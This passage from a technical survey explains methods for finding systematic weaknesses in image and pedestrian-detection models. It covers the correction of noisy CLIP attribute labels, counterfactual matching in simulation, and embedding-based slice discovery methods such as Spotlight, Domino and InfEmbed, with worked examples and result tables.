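These are two equations with two unknowns, p(e|S) and p(e|notS). Multiplying the first by p_notC and the second by (1 − p_C), then subtracting, eliminates p(e|notS). The factor that remains in front of p(e|S) is p_C · p_notC − (1 − p_C)(1 − p_notC), which simplifies to p_C + p_notC − 1. Dividing by it gives the correction:

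p(e|S) = [p(e|C) · p_notC + p(e|notC) · (p_C − 1)] / (p_C + p_notC − 1)

With the numbers above, this is (0.20 × 0.95 − 0.10 × 0.30) / 0.65 = 0.246. The corresponding rate for people without dark clothing is 0.092. Correction therefore widens the gap between the groups from 10 points to 15.4. The observed gap is 0.65 times the corrected gap, so the denominator is the fraction of the true gap that remains after labelling errors.

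Chen and colleagues write that wrong labels are unlikely to affect HiBug2's results much, because a few misplaced images hardly change a slice's average. The formula supports this when both precisions are 0.98, since 96% of the gap remains. But only half of the gap remains when the precisions are 0.55 and 0.95, as they were for skin colour in one of the driving datasets.

Gannamaneni and colleagues tested the correction on a synthetic table with 200,000 rows and nine two-valued attributes. They planted errors, corrupted the labels to three degrees and repeated each test 100 times. With good labels, the correction made little difference. With medium and poor labels, the observed gaps shrank, and a search that used them missed many weak slices. The corrected rates were close to the true ones or too high, and the merged list contained most of the weak slices along with some false ones. The researchers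 consider it safer to overestimate a weakness than underestimate it. However, the formula assumes that labelling errors and model errors are uncorrelated, and they built the table to satisfy that assumption.

### When the correction fails

If both precisions are near 0.5, the denominator is near 0 and the formula magnifies small differences. With precisions of 0.55 and 0.50, for example, it multiplies an observed gap by 20. When the denominator is exactly 0, both labelled groups contain the same share of people in dark clothing, so comparing them gives no information about clothing. The Systematic Weakness Detector discards slices with a denominator close to 0.

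The precisions are estimates. When people check 60 crops and find 70% of the labels correct, the standard error is about six percentage points. The corrected rate in the example would be 0.279 if the true precision were 0.58, and 0.223 if it were 0.82. Rules with two conditions are more sensitive to these errors because the method combines the corrections for both attributes and multiplies their denominators, so two denominators of 0.5 give 0.25.

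A larger sample would reduce this uncertainty, but it would not help if the labelling errors and the detector's errors have a common cause. In the example, CLIP overlooked 40 people in dark clothing among the 800 (5%). These people may be standing in deep shadow, where the detector also has trouble. Suppose the detector misses 24 of them. The observed rates and the precisions are the same as before, so the formula still gives 0.246, but the true error rate for dark clothing is about 0.33 if the detector treats everyone else alike regardless of label. With a different pattern of errors, the formula could instead give too high a rate.

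Gannamaneni and colleagues derived two extra terms that would account for this dependence, and they report that independence did not always hold in their experiments. Estimating these terms would require people to label many examples of every combination of attributes, so the method leaves the terms out.

### A check on celebrity photos

People have labelled 40 attributes in each of the celebrity photos from the earlier SliceLine example, so the method's results can be compared with the right answer. The dataset, CelebA, contains 202,599 portraits, and the classifier recognised a person in 94.4% of them. Gannamaneni and colleagues ran the search with CLIP's labels and also with the human labels, a version they call the oracle.

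The classifier tended to label photos of people with hats as "artifact", probably because it treated the hat as the main object. The table gives the error rates for the seven highest-ranked rules of the Systematic Weakness Detector.

| Rule | Observed, with CLIP's labels | Corrected | True, with human labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hat, no beard | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Hat, not smiling | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
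| Hat, female | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Hat, young | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Hat, no eyeglasses | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Hat, no goatee | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Hat, not bald | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.44 |

These seven rules include the oracle's top six. Every observed rate is too low, by 16 points on average. The corrected rates are off by about 10 points, and all but one are too high. The correction therefore shows that hats are a serious problem, but it does not reliably show which second condition makes it worse. Women with hats ranked third after the correction, although they had by far the highest true error rate.

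The correction also removed a false finding. Without it, the top rule was "wearing a hat and pale skin", which the method discarded as unreliable because CLIP recognises pale skin so badly. Among the top 60 slices, the merged list contained every weak slice that the oracle found, along with some false alarms.

Gannamaneni and colleagues then compared the oracle with three methods that search embeddings without using attributes. They measured the overlap between each method's worst slice and each of the oracle's top five as the number of images in both slices divided by the number in at least one. The overlap was 0.13 to 0.24 for Domino, 0.31 to 0.32 for Spotlight and 0.11 to 0.16 for a method based on a linear classifier. Domino's slice held 64% of the classifier's failures, probably too many to share one describable cause. One of its descriptions was "a photo of the vocalist person". The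 linear method produced a useful phrase, "a photo of a person wearing a hat", but no second condition.

The comparison favours rules, because the oracle uses the same attributes and search algorithm as the method it is used to evaluate. A clustering method that found a real weakness outside those attributes would score badly. Such a weakness could exist, since most failures fell outside even the broadest hat rule in the table. That rule covers 9,795 photos with an error rate of 0.44, or about 4,300 of roughly 11,300 failures. The experiment does show that an engineer could act on "women wearing hats" but would not know what to do with Domino's slice.

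### Results for three pedestrian models

Gannamaneni and colleagues applied the method to three models, each on a different dataset. Faster R-CNN draws boxes around pedestrians in BDD100k, a dataset with many night scenes. SETR labels each pixel in Cityscapes, which shows German cities. Panoptic-FCN also labels pixels, in RailSem19, a dataset recorded from trains and trams.

The next table shows how often CLIP's labels were right. Each cell gives the precision of the two labels, then, in brackets, the denominator of the correction.

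| Labels | BDD100k | Cityscapes | RailSem19 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult / young | 0.95 / 0.69 (0.64) | 0.99 / 0.56 (0.55) | 0.97 / 0.42 (0.39) |
| Male / female | 0.94 / 0.84 (0.78) | 0.97 / 0.97 (0.94) | 0.94 / 0.85 (0.79) |
| Bright / dark clothing | 0.81 / 0.76 (0.57) | 0.85 / 0.65 (0.50) | 0.79 / 0.82 (0.61) |
| White / dark skin | 0.99 / 0.82 (0.81) | 0.95 / 0.55 (0.50) | 0.89 / 0.56 (0.45) |
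| Blurry / not blurry | 0.71 / 0.48 (0.19) | 0.63 / 0.95 (0.58) | 0.87 / 0.84 (0.71) |

CLIP was least reliable for some of the groups that matter most in a fairness assessment. On RailSem19, more than half of the pedestrians it labelled "young" were adults. On Cityscapes, human reviewers judged that 45% of the pedestrians it labelled as dark-skinned were not.

These are the worst slices among the top five for each model:

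| Model and dataset | Overall error rate | Worst slice | Pedestrians in slice | Corrected error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100k | 0.057 | Occluded, not blurry | 319 | 0.221 |
| SETR, Cityscapes | 0.015 | Adult, dark skin | 690 | 0.105 |
| Panoptic-FCN, RailSem19 | 0.644 | Young, dark skin | 173 | 1.00 |

The BDD100k result is partly reliable. The dataset records occlusion, so CLIP's mistakes do not affect that condition, and a detector plausibly misses people who are partly hidden. The "not blurry" condition is less reliable. It appears in all five of the top slices, including one with dark clothing (0.210) and one with no second condition (0.126), which would mean that the detector does worse on sharp pictures than on blurred ones. But 52% of the crops with this label were blurry. The denominator in the correction is 0.19, so an observed gap of two points becomes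 a corrected gap of more than ten. With 60 checks per label, the denominator's standard error is about 0.09, and its true value could be close to zero.

All five of the top slices on Cityscapes include dark skin. The corrected error rate for dark-skinned pedestrians was 0.059, about four times the overall rate. This could be an important disparity, but nearly half of the labels behind it are wrong, and the researchers mention that many of the dataset's scenes are rather grey. If CLIP tends to label people in shadow as dark-skinned, and SETR performs worse in shadow, the method would find a weakness for dark skin even if skin colour made no difference. The corrected figures are also inconsistent. The 690 dark-skinned adults would account for 72 errors (690 × 0.1046), but all 997 dark-skinned pedestrians would account for only 59.

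On RailSem19 the model failed on 64% of all pedestrians. An error rate 1.5 times as high would be 97%, so the researchers accepted any slice above the average. Four of the top five slices included the label "young", which had a corrected error rate of 0.866 by itself. The paper gives a rate of 1.00 for young people with dark skin but lists this slice as 0.46 worse than the average, which implies a corrected rate of 1.10. No real error rate can exceed 1, so the value was presumably capped at 1 and does not mean that the model failed on everyone in the slice. Both labels in the rule have low precision, and together their denominators come to 0.18.

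Another problem is that two of the models may have been tested on images they were trained on. The researchers tested Faster R-CNN on BDD100k's validation images, but because Cityscapes and RailSem19 are smaller, they used both the training and validation images from those datasets. The models tested on these two datasets had been trained on data from the same collections. A model usually does better on images it has already seen, so the error rates may be too low, and the slices may look different on new images.

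More reliable results on age and skin colour would need better labels. *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool for manually labelling age, sex and skin tone in common driving datasets, and measures how well the annotators agreed with one another. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) evaluates the DETR detector on FACET, a dataset that already has skin tone labels. An analyst could use such labels in the same rule search with much less correction, though people also struggle to judge age or skin colour from a small, dark crop.

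### Leaving out small pedestrians

Gannamaneni and colleagues had three reasons for removing small pedestrians before the search. Neither CLIP nor a person can tell the age or gender of a figure a few pixels high. Small figures are usually far away, which gives the vehicle more time to brake. Detectors are also known to do badly on small figures, so size would have dominated the ranking and hidden other weaknesses.

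As a result, the error rates in the table cover only pedestrians who appear large enough to label. The paper gives neither the cut-off nor the number of people removed. Selecting for clear labels can exclude many pedestrians. In their 2023 study, Gannamaneni and colleagues kept only boxes in Cityscapes and RailSem19 that had at least 25,000 pixels and contained a single person. This left 60 and 63 pedestrians, numbers they deliberately kept low so that two people could check every label.

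The cut-off also affects some groups more than others. A child has a smaller box than an adult at the same distance, so a filter on area can remove a child but keep an adult standing beside them. It can also remove people only a few metres away when a parked car hides most of their body. Distant pedestrians can matter too, because a car at 100 km/h needs four times the braking distance it needs at 50 km/h. A team could avoid part of this loss by searching small pedestrians separately, using only attributes that remain reliable at that size, such as distance, occlusion and time of day.

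### Does the attribute cause the errors?

Even with perfect labels, a weak slice may be named after an attribute that doesn't cause the errors. Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020), in *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*, describe a network's weakness as latent until particular input triggers an error. The attribute in a slice's name may be that trigger or may only occur alongside it. For example, a detector may miss pedestrians in dark clothing because the street lighting in those images is poor.

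A simulator makes it easier to tell these cases apart. In *Semantic Concept Testing in Autonomous Driving by Extraction of Object-Level Annotations*, Gannamaneni, Houben and Akila (2021) modified the driving simulator CARLA to record which of its 26 pedestrian characters appears where in each image. Each character has a known gender, age, skin colour and clothing, so no model is needed to infer these attributes. They generated 10,099 images and used 7,394 of them to train a network that marks the pixels belonging to pedestrians. They also made test images that varied only the character, by placing each of the 26 at the same spot, or only the position, by moving one character around the scene. The network performed well on some characters that were rare in the training data and badly on some that were common, so frequency alone did not explain its weak spots.

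*Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals* uses the same simulated data to look for causes without generating new images. The researchers took 24,424 pedestrian entries from the training images, each with the network's IoU for that person. Two characters, numbers 9 and 23, had a much lower average IoU than the best four. The researchers compared each entry with its closest counterpart to find out whether the characters themselves caused the difference.

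The procedure takes two characters and goes through the entries of the one with fewer. For each entry, it finds the other character's most similar entry, judged by distance from the car, visible share of the body, number of pixels, size of the box and horizontal position, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. It discards pairs that are more than 0.2 apart and averages the difference in IoU over the rest. If the gap in IoU disappears, the character was probably not the cause, but if it remains, something about the character's appearance probably matters.

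| Better character | Gap to no. 9, all entries | Gap to no. 9, matched | Gap to no. 23, all entries | Gap to no. 23, matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.163 | 0.009 | 0.183 | 0.222 |
| 8 | 0.156 | 0.051 | 0.176 | 0.238 |
| 24 | 0.174 | 0.023 | 0.193 | 0.221 |
| 26 | 0.183 | −0.027 | 0.203 | 0.240 |

Characters 9 and 23 looked equally weak at first. After matching, most of the gap for character 9 disappeared, so its low score was mainly due to appearing in harder positions. Character 4's results support this explanation, since its average IoU was 0.41 in the entries that resembled those of character 9 and 0.60 in the unmatched entries. Adding more training images of character 9 would probably have been wasted effort. For character 23 the gap grew slightly, so its appearance is a likely cause. It also had only half as many training entries as character 26, which had the best results.

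The study has limits that matter for safety. It leaves out every pedestrian with an IoU of 0, which are the ones the network missed completely. Its explanation of why the network outlines some people badly may therefore not explain why it misses others. All entries come from the network's training images. Matching can also rule out only the five measures it includes as explanations. Brightness is not one of them, so if character 23 had often stood in shadow, the table could not show it.

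The analyst must also choose what to match. Children have smaller boxes than adults at the same distance, so matching on box size compares each child with an adult further away and removes the disadvantage of being short. This is the right comparison for testing whether the network has trouble with children's faces or clothes. But to test whether the car is more likely to overlook a child than an adult at a crossing 20 metres ahead, the analyst should match on distance and let box size vary.

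On real images, an analyst could apply the same matching to the dark-skin slices in Cityscapes, for instance by pairing people of similar distance, occlusion and brightness. The skin-colour labels would have to be better than CLIP's, because 45% of the people CLIP places in the dark-skinned group are mislabelled. Simulation avoids this labelling problem, but Gannamaneni and colleagues warned in 2023 that findings from synthetic images may not carry over to networks trained on real ones. A cause identified in CARLA must therefore still be tested on the kind of road data that the vehicle's own detector will face.

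## Clustering examples by their learned representation and their errors

If a dataset has no useful attributes, an analyst can still cluster its examples by their embeddings and the tested model's result on each one, such as its loss, confidence or predicted label. The analyst then ranks the clusters by error. Clusters based on embeddings alone would reflect the most obvious differences in content, which may be unrelated to the errors.

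Appending the loss to the embedding as one more number often fails. Eyuboglu and colleagues tried this and suspect that the other numbers, often several hundred, outweighed the loss. If errors get too much weight, the algorithm instead groups examples that have only their errors in common.

### Choosing an embedding

The embedding can come from the tested model itself, usually from its last hidden layer. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) argue for this choice in *No Subclass Left Behind*. The model computes its prediction from that layer alone. If X-rays of collapsed lungs with and without a chest drain had the same distribution of embeddings, the model would be equally accurate on both. A gap in accuracy between groups in the same class therefore means that the weak group's embeddings lie at least partly apart from the rest.

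A weak slice may not lie far enough from other examples in the model's representation to form its own cluster. Sohoni and colleagues tested a model that had to recognise blond hair in celebrity photos and did badly on blond men, who made up 6% of the blond people. Clustering with the model's own embedding put about 88% of the blond men in one cluster, but they made up only about 14% of it. With embeddings from BiT, an image model pretrained on a very large dataset, the best cluster contained 68% of the blond men, and they made up 93% of it. On the other three datasets, however, the tested model's own embedding worked better.

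*Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (Jain, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) describes another weakness of the tested model's embedding. A network that fits its training data perfectly may have memorised the rare examples. A model that judges age from faces might then embed the few older women in its training data very differently from older women it has never seen.

Eyuboglu and colleagues created weak slices in photo datasets and tried to recover them with embeddings from the tested model and from two outside models, CLIP and BiT. They measured what share of a discovered slice's ten most typical members belonged to the true slice. This share was nearly 15 percentage points higher with CLIP or BiT than with the tested model's own embedding. The gap was much smaller when the model relied on a misleading correlation, which makes sense because a model that uses chest drains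 to detect collapsed lungs must represent the drains. A model's own embedding is therefore useful for finding features it relies on, while an outside embedding can reveal differences that the model barely represents.

An embedding from another model can also miss relevant features. CLIP was trained on internet images and probably represents X-rays poorly, so Eyuboglu and colleagues trained separate embeddings on X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) planted weaknesses in models trained on synthetic pictures. Methods that used another model's embedding were more sensitive to which features defined the weak slice, such as texture or the presence of a circle.

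### Searching for one region of high loss

Some methods look for a single region where the model does badly and ignore the rest of the data. d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, use a ball in the tested model's embedding space. Spotlight takes the embedding x_i and the loss ℓ_i of each example and assigns the example a weight:

k_i = max(1 − τ‖x_i − μ‖², 0)

The weight is 1 at the centre μ and falls to 0 at a distance of 1/√τ. The algorithm moves the centre and changes the radius to maximise the weighted average loss, as long as the weights add up to at least S:

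maximise Σ k_i ℓ_i / Σ k_i, subject to Σ k_i ≥ S

Without the minimum S, the best ball would contain only the example with the highest loss. The search starts with a ball that covers the whole dataset and gradually shrinks it. To find another region, Spotlight reduces the loss of each example in proportion to its weight in the first region, then searches again.

For a model that classified faces by gender, the first five regions consisted mainly of faces in profile, young children, faces in shadow or partly hidden, Black people in poor light, and Asian people. For a model trained to judge sentiment in English, the first region contained Amazon reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently rated negative. The reviews with the highest loss were almost all mislabelled, so sorting by loss would not have revealed this error.

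Spotlight uses only the size of the loss, so it can group false alarms and missed detections in one region if their losses are the same. d'Eon and colleagues also expect trouble with bird classifiers that have learned to recognise land or water in the background instead of the bird. The embedding would then mostly describe backgrounds, and moving the region would hardly change which birds it contains. They warn that a model may have serious problems even if Spotlight finds none.

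Jain and colleagues divide the space with a flat boundary instead of a ball. For each class, they train a linear support vector machine (SVM) on CLIP embeddings to predict whether the tested model was right. The direction perpendicular to the boundary is the "failure direction", and an example's position along it shows how strongly it resembles the errors. The SVM's accuracy on held-out examples indicates how consistent the errors are.

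The researchers tested the method on a model that predicted age and had learned to associate age with gender. Older women and younger men made up 33% of the data but 89% of the images that the method flagged as likely errors. When they strengthened the association in the training data, the linear classifier's accuracy also rose.

The method finds only one direction per class, so it cannot list several weaknesses separately. A flat boundary also cannot separate a middle group from the groups on both sides. If a detector fails on very dark and very bright images but works on those in between, no single brightness cut-off separates its errors from its correct predictions.

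Yu and colleagues allow the region to have an irregular shape. Photos that range from light snow to a blizzard may form a long, curved band in the embedding space, with its two ends far from any common centre. Neighbouring photos along the band are still similar. The method therefore links each example to its k nearest neighbours, with k = 10 in the experiments, and sets q_ij to 1 if example j is among the neighbours of example i and to 0 otherwise. The manifold compactness of a slice S is

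MC(S) = (1/|S|) · Σ q_ij, summed over all i and j in S

Manifold compactness is the number of an example's ten nearest neighbours that also belong to the slice, averaged over the slice's examples. Variance, which measures distance from a centre, can make a narrower group look less coherent than the broader group that contains it. In CLIP embeddings of celebrity photos, for example, variance was higher for blond men (39.6) than for all blond people (36.2). Manifold compactness was higher for the narrower group in every comparison the researchers made.

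Their search algorithm gives each example a weight w_i between 0 and 1 and solves

maximise Σ w_i ℓ_i + λ Σ w_i w_j q_ij, subject to Σ w_i ≤ αn

The first term rewards high loss, and the second rewards links between the selected examples. The user sets the balance between the terms with λ and the slice's share of the n examples with α. On new photos of blond people, the model's accuracy was 76.4% overall and 33.8% in the discovered slice. All the photos sampled from the slice showed men. With λ = 0, accuracy in the slice was six points lower, at 27.8%, but manifold compactness, which measures the slice's coherence, fell from 8.09 to 2.94.

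The method needs only a loss for each example, so it also works for object detectors. Yu and colleagues applied it to a YOLOv7 detector on the driving dataset BDD100k. For pedestrians, average precision, a standard detection score, was 53.8% in the slice it found and 71.4% overall, and all the sampled images from the slice showed night scenes. The slice's compactness was 6.60, compared with 2.05 for Spotlight's slice. This comparison favours the method because it maximises compactness directly, but it also came closer than Spotlight to known weak slices in a separate benchmark.

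The fixed slice size is a drawback. If α is 1%, the method returns a quarter of a weak group that makes up 4% of the data, and has to fill the slice with other examples when the group makes up 0.2%. The method would also favour near-duplicates, such as successive frames of one video, because they are one another's nearest neighbours.

### Dividing all the data into clusters

GEORGE, a method by Sohoni and colleagues, splits each labelled class into clusters and measures the model's accuracy on each one. It clusters the model's embeddings after compressing them to a few dimensions with UMAP, which is designed to keep neighbouring points close together. The clustering usually does not use the model's errors, but GEORGE can also cluster examples by their distance from the model's decision boundary.

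Sohoni and colleagues first tried k-means, which assigns each example to the nearest of k centres, and Gaussian mixtures, which describe each cluster by a bell-shaped distribution. Both often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones, and these were frequently the rare subclasses on which the model did badly. GEORGE therefore splits the data into more clusters than seem necessary and discards those that look spurious. In one test, a model had to distinguish the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and the researchers removed most of the 8s so that they made up 1.2% of the 5–9 class. In 80% of the runs, GEORGE found a cluster that contained about three quarters of the 8s, and slightly more than half of the examples in that cluster were 8s.

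Mixed clusters make a weakness look milder than it is. On a dataset of land birds and water birds, the model was right 97.3% of the time overall but only 63.3% of the time on its worst subclass. GEORGE's worst cluster still revealed a problem, but the model's accuracy on it was 76.8%. GEORGE also cannot return a weakness that spans several classes, because it searches inside each class separately. On ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 classes, Spotlight found a region of images showing green plants, often with an animal hiding among them. d'Eon and colleagues found that GEORGE's clustering failed there when splitting the 50 test images in each class any further.

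PlaneSpot, by Plumb and colleagues, also takes one class at a time but includes the model's confidence in the correct label. It reduces the tested model's embedding to two coordinates, scales both to run from 0 to 1, and adds the confidence, multiplied by a weight w, as a third. Because the embedding supplies only two coordinates, it is much less likely to outweigh the confidence. PlaneSpot then clusters the points with a Gaussian mixture and ranks the clusters by error rate times number of errors. A cluster with 10 errors among 12 examples, which scores 8.3, therefore ranks above one with 20 errors among 100, which scores 4.

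Two dimensions may not be enough to separate every group. In two-dimensional maps of several large datasets, Plumb and colleagues could see weak slices known from earlier work. Many of these slices formed a tiny cluster or an unusual shape that a standard clustering algorithm would be unlikely to return, so the researchers suggest letting people draw the boundaries themselves.

Domino handles errors inside the clustering model. It assumes that each example comes from one of several clusters, and that each cluster has its own typical content z, true labels y and predicted labels ŷ. The algorithm adjusts the clusters to maximise

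Σ_i log Σ_j P(S_j) · P(z_i | S_j) · [P(y_i | S_j) · P(ŷ_i | S_j)]^γ

Here P(S_j) is the share of the data in cluster j, and P(z_i | S_j) is high if the embedding of example i resembles the others in that cluster. The bracketed term is high if the example's true and predicted labels are common in the cluster, and γ sets how much the labels count.

Suppose a detector misses 56 of 400 stop signs. Of the 80 signs in snow it misses 40, and of the 320 in clear weather it misses 16. Half of the photos in each group come from cities and half from the countryside, with misses split evenly, and the embedding separates city from countryside more strongly than snow from clear weather. An analyst who asks for two clusters could get these results:

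| γ | One cluster | Missed | Other cluster | Missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 200 city photos | 14% | 200 countryside photos | 14% |
| Moderate | 80 photos with snow | 50% | 320 photos in clear weather | 5% |
| Very large | 56 missed signs | 100% | 344 detected signs | 0% |

At γ = 0 the bracketed term equals 1 for every example, so the errors do not affect the result. If γ is very large, the content has no effect, and the algorithm returns the trivial slice of all errors, which contains 40 photos with snow and 16 without.

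Eyuboglu and colleagues used γ = 10. If a missed sign could belong to a cluster where 80% of signs are missed or to one where 20% are, the prediction favours the first by a factor of 4 at γ = 1 and by about a million at γ = 10. The embedding can still outweigh the prediction, because Domino's embeddings have up to 256 coordinates. If 128 of them each favoured the other cluster by a factor of 1.2, the combined factor would be about 14 billion. The right value of γ therefore depends on the embedding. The researchers advise lowering γ when the slices look incoherent and raising it when their error rates are too low.

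Domino ranks clusters by how much the shares of the predicted labels differ from those of the true labels, which can hide a weakness. If a cluster consists of ten false alarms and ten missed detections, half of the true labels and half of the predicted labels are positive, so the difference is zero even though every prediction is wrong. Domino makes such clusters less likely by starting each one with examples that have the same true and predicted labels as one another. For weaknesses due to a misleading correlation, grouping photos by these two labels alone worked better than the full mixture model.

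### Grouping errors by their cause

Examples that look alike may be wrong for different reasons. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, therefore define a coherent slice as one whose errors have the same root cause in the training data. They use influence functions, which estimate how much the loss on a test example z would change if developers removed a training example z′ and retrained the model:

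I(z′, z) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. InfEmbed treats two test examples as having the same cause if the same training examples help or harm the model's predictions on them. Comparing test examples directly would require one number per training example for each, so InfEmbed compresses each test example to about 100 numbers that approximately preserve the influences, then clusters these with k-means.

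A simplified case shows how errors enter the clustering. If the calculation uses only the model's last layer and leaves out H, the similarity of two examples is

(y − p)ᵀ(y′ − p′) · xᵀx′

where y is the true label written as zeros and a one, p the predicted probabilities and x the last-layer embedding. Take a model that labels news articles as "business" or "world". For a business article to which it gives a 10% chance of being business, y − p is (0.9, −0.9). The first factor is 1.62 for two such errors, 0.18 for one of them and a business article that the model got right with 90% confidence, and −1.62 for one of them and the opposite error. Errors of the same kind therefore attract each other if their content is similar, and the method needs no γ to balance the two.

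Wang and colleagues examined a news classifier with four labels that made 475 errors on 7,600 articles. Nine slices with at most 10% accuracy held 452 articles, about 438 of them errors, or over 90% of all errors. This comes close to sorting the errors by type. One slice consisted of 45 business articles that the model had labelled "world". The researchers suggest that the model may react to country names.

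InfEmbed can also list the training examples that most harmed the model's performance on a slice. In ImageNet, one slice combined vine snakes and analogue clocks, which few people would have grouped together. The most harmful training images all contained a clock hand, which resembles a thin snake. The user still has to spot the shared feature, and the method can only find kinds of error that occur in the test data.

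CB-SLICE, by Konforti and colleagues, looks for the cause of errors inside the model. It works on concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts such as "medium size" or "water background" before they predict the label. It has three steps and uses only the examples that the model got wrong.

1. It switches each concept on and off and measures how much the predicted label changes. For each class, it keeps the concepts with the largest effect.
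2. It clusters the errors with a Gaussian mixture, using the model's scores for these concepts. Two extra terms encourage the members of a cluster to share both the true and the predicted values of the concepts.
3. It describes each cluster by the concepts that would most change an example's membership if they were switched.

Konforti and colleagues tested the method on four datasets with known weak groups. The table covers models trained to predict concepts first and labels afterwards. It shows the share of the ten most typical members of the best-matching slice that belonged to the known group.

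| Dataset | CB-SLICE | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | Spotlight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Land and water birds | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Celebrity photos | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Sums of two digits | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The difference was larger for whole slices. On the bird photos, 70% of the members of CB-SLICE's matching slices belonged to the known groups, compared with 17% for Domino. The researchers think that part of this advantage comes from leaving out correct predictions rather than from the concepts. The test also suits CB-SLICE, which can name only listed concepts, because the lists included the attributes that define the weak groups, such as the background behind a bird.

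The concepts also help distinguish two kinds of failure. In the digit task, CB-SLICE found that the model systematically read a 3 on the right as a 2, and so gave a sum of 5 instead of 6. In another slice, the model recognised both digits as 1 but added them wrongly. In training, 90% of the pairs of ones had been red, and the pairs in this slice were not. A developer could collect more varied threes for the first failure and more pairs of ones in other colours for the second.

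CB-SLICE clusters only errors, so its descriptions don't show how often the model fails on the examples that fit them. For example, it found a slice of land birds that the model had misclassified as water birds, some of them photographed on water. Yet the model correctly classified about 80% of all land birds on water. The slice's concepts suggested that size partly explained the errors, since about 94% of the birds labelled "medium size" in the dataset were water birds.

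### The number and size of the groups

All these methods need some setting that determines how finely they divide the data.

| Method | Setting |
| --- | --- |
| Spotlight | Minimum total weight, 2% of the data for images and 5% for other data |
| GEORGE | Number of clusters chosen by how well separated they are, then split further |
| Domino | 25 clusters, of which the user sees those with the most errors |
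| PlaneSpot | Number of clusters chosen by a statistical criterion that penalises complexity |
| Manifold compactness | Slice size, 5% of validation sets with fewer than 5,000 examples and 1% of larger ones |
| InfEmbed | Number of clusters, or a rule for accuracy and size |
| CB-SLICE | Number of clusters at which the training loss stops improving |

Groups that are too large can merge separate weaknesses. Plumb and colleagues tested Spotlight, Domino, PlaneSpot and an older method called Barlow on models with one to three planted weaknesses. All four found a smaller share of the weaknesses when a model had more of them, and merging explained a significant part of the failures. If a method puts signs in snow and signs in glare into one group, a person may notice only the snow and leave the glare problem unfixed.

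Groups that are too small split one weakness into several or pick up errors that cluster by chance. One setting may not suit all of a model's weaknesses, because they can differ in size. Plumb and colleagues found two values of Spotlight's minimum weight that did almost equally well on average but differed clearly in whether they found broad or narrow weak slices. They could compare settings only because they had planted the weaknesses and knew what they were, which a developer with a real model does not.

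Wang and colleagues let the user define what counts as a problem, for example at least 25 examples with at most 40% accuracy, so the number of clusters doesn't have to be chosen in advance. InfEmbed splits the data into three clusters, then keeps splitting each one until it meets the definition or becomes too small. On 5,000 ImageNet photos, this produced 25 slices containing 954 photos in total. Like Slice Finder, InfEmbed does not split a group that already qualifies.

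## Describing a discovered group in words

A clustering method returns groups of images without descriptions, and it is often hard to guess what the images in a group have in common. Yuan, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *VibE*, interviewed seven engineers about how they analyse errors. One had looked at the photos in which a food detector located burgers least accurately, and found other dishes in every photo. This engineer could not tell whether the fries, the bread, both or neither caused the errors. The seven engineers seldom tested their guesses about causes before changing the model or its data.

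### Retrieving a phrase for a cluster

Domino looks for a descriptive phrase automatically in the embedding space that images and text share. Eyuboglu and colleagues first assemble thousands of candidate phrases. For ordinary photos, they put each of the 10,000 most frequent words in English Wikipedia into the template "a photo of …". For portraits, the language model BERT filled the gaps in thirty templates, and for X-rays the candidates came from physicians' reports. Domino then averages the embeddings of the images in the slice, subtracts the average for the slice's most common class, and returns the phrase t that maximises

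t · (z_slice − z_class)

Suppose the embedding has only two coordinates, one for stop signs and one for snow. A slice of missed stop signs averages (0.9, 0.5), and all stop signs average (0.9, 0.1). The phrase "a photo of a stop sign" lies at (1, 0) and "a photo of snow" at (0, 1). The stop-sign phrase has a dot product of 0.9 with the slice average and the snow phrase 0.5, so using these scores would give the slice a name that fits the whole class. Subtracting the class average from the slice average leaves (0, 0.4). The stop-sign phrase then scores 0 and the snow phrase 0.4, so the slice gets the name "a photo of snow".

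Eyuboglu and colleagues tested this step on photo datasets with known weak slices. Domino ranked the slice's name or a synonym first in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on why the model was weak, and in the top ten in 49% to 57%. This is far better than chance with thousands of candidate phrases, but the first phrase was still usually wrong.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a newer method that subtracts the class average from every image's embedding before clustering, so that the clusters reflect an object's surroundings more than the object itself. A generative vision-language model then receives a collage of images from each cluster and describes it in five words, ranked by importance, so the method doesn't need a list of candidate phrases.

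### Ranking captions along a failure direction

Jain and colleagues describe the boundary between errors and correct predictions instead of the average member of a group. Their linear classifier already provides a direction w in CLIP's embedding space, which points from the errors towards the correct predictions. They take a reference caption r that fits the whole class, such as "a photo of a person", and a more specific caption c, such as "a photo of a person with a moustache". The caption's score is

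w · (c − r) / ‖c − r‖

The difference c − r isolates what the extra words add. Dividing this difference by its length stops captions from scoring higher just because they lie further from r. The captions with the most negative scores describe the hardest images.

The researchers tested the ranking on 20 broad classes of photos, each made up of five subclasses. In each class, they removed most of the training images for one subclass, such as beavers among the aquatic mammals. The caption naming that subclass ranked first in 80% of the classes and in the top two in 95%. There were only five captions to choose from, so random guessing would have scored 20% and 40%. The right caption was also always on the list, which an analyst looking for an unknown weakness can't guarantee.

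### Testing a description on new images

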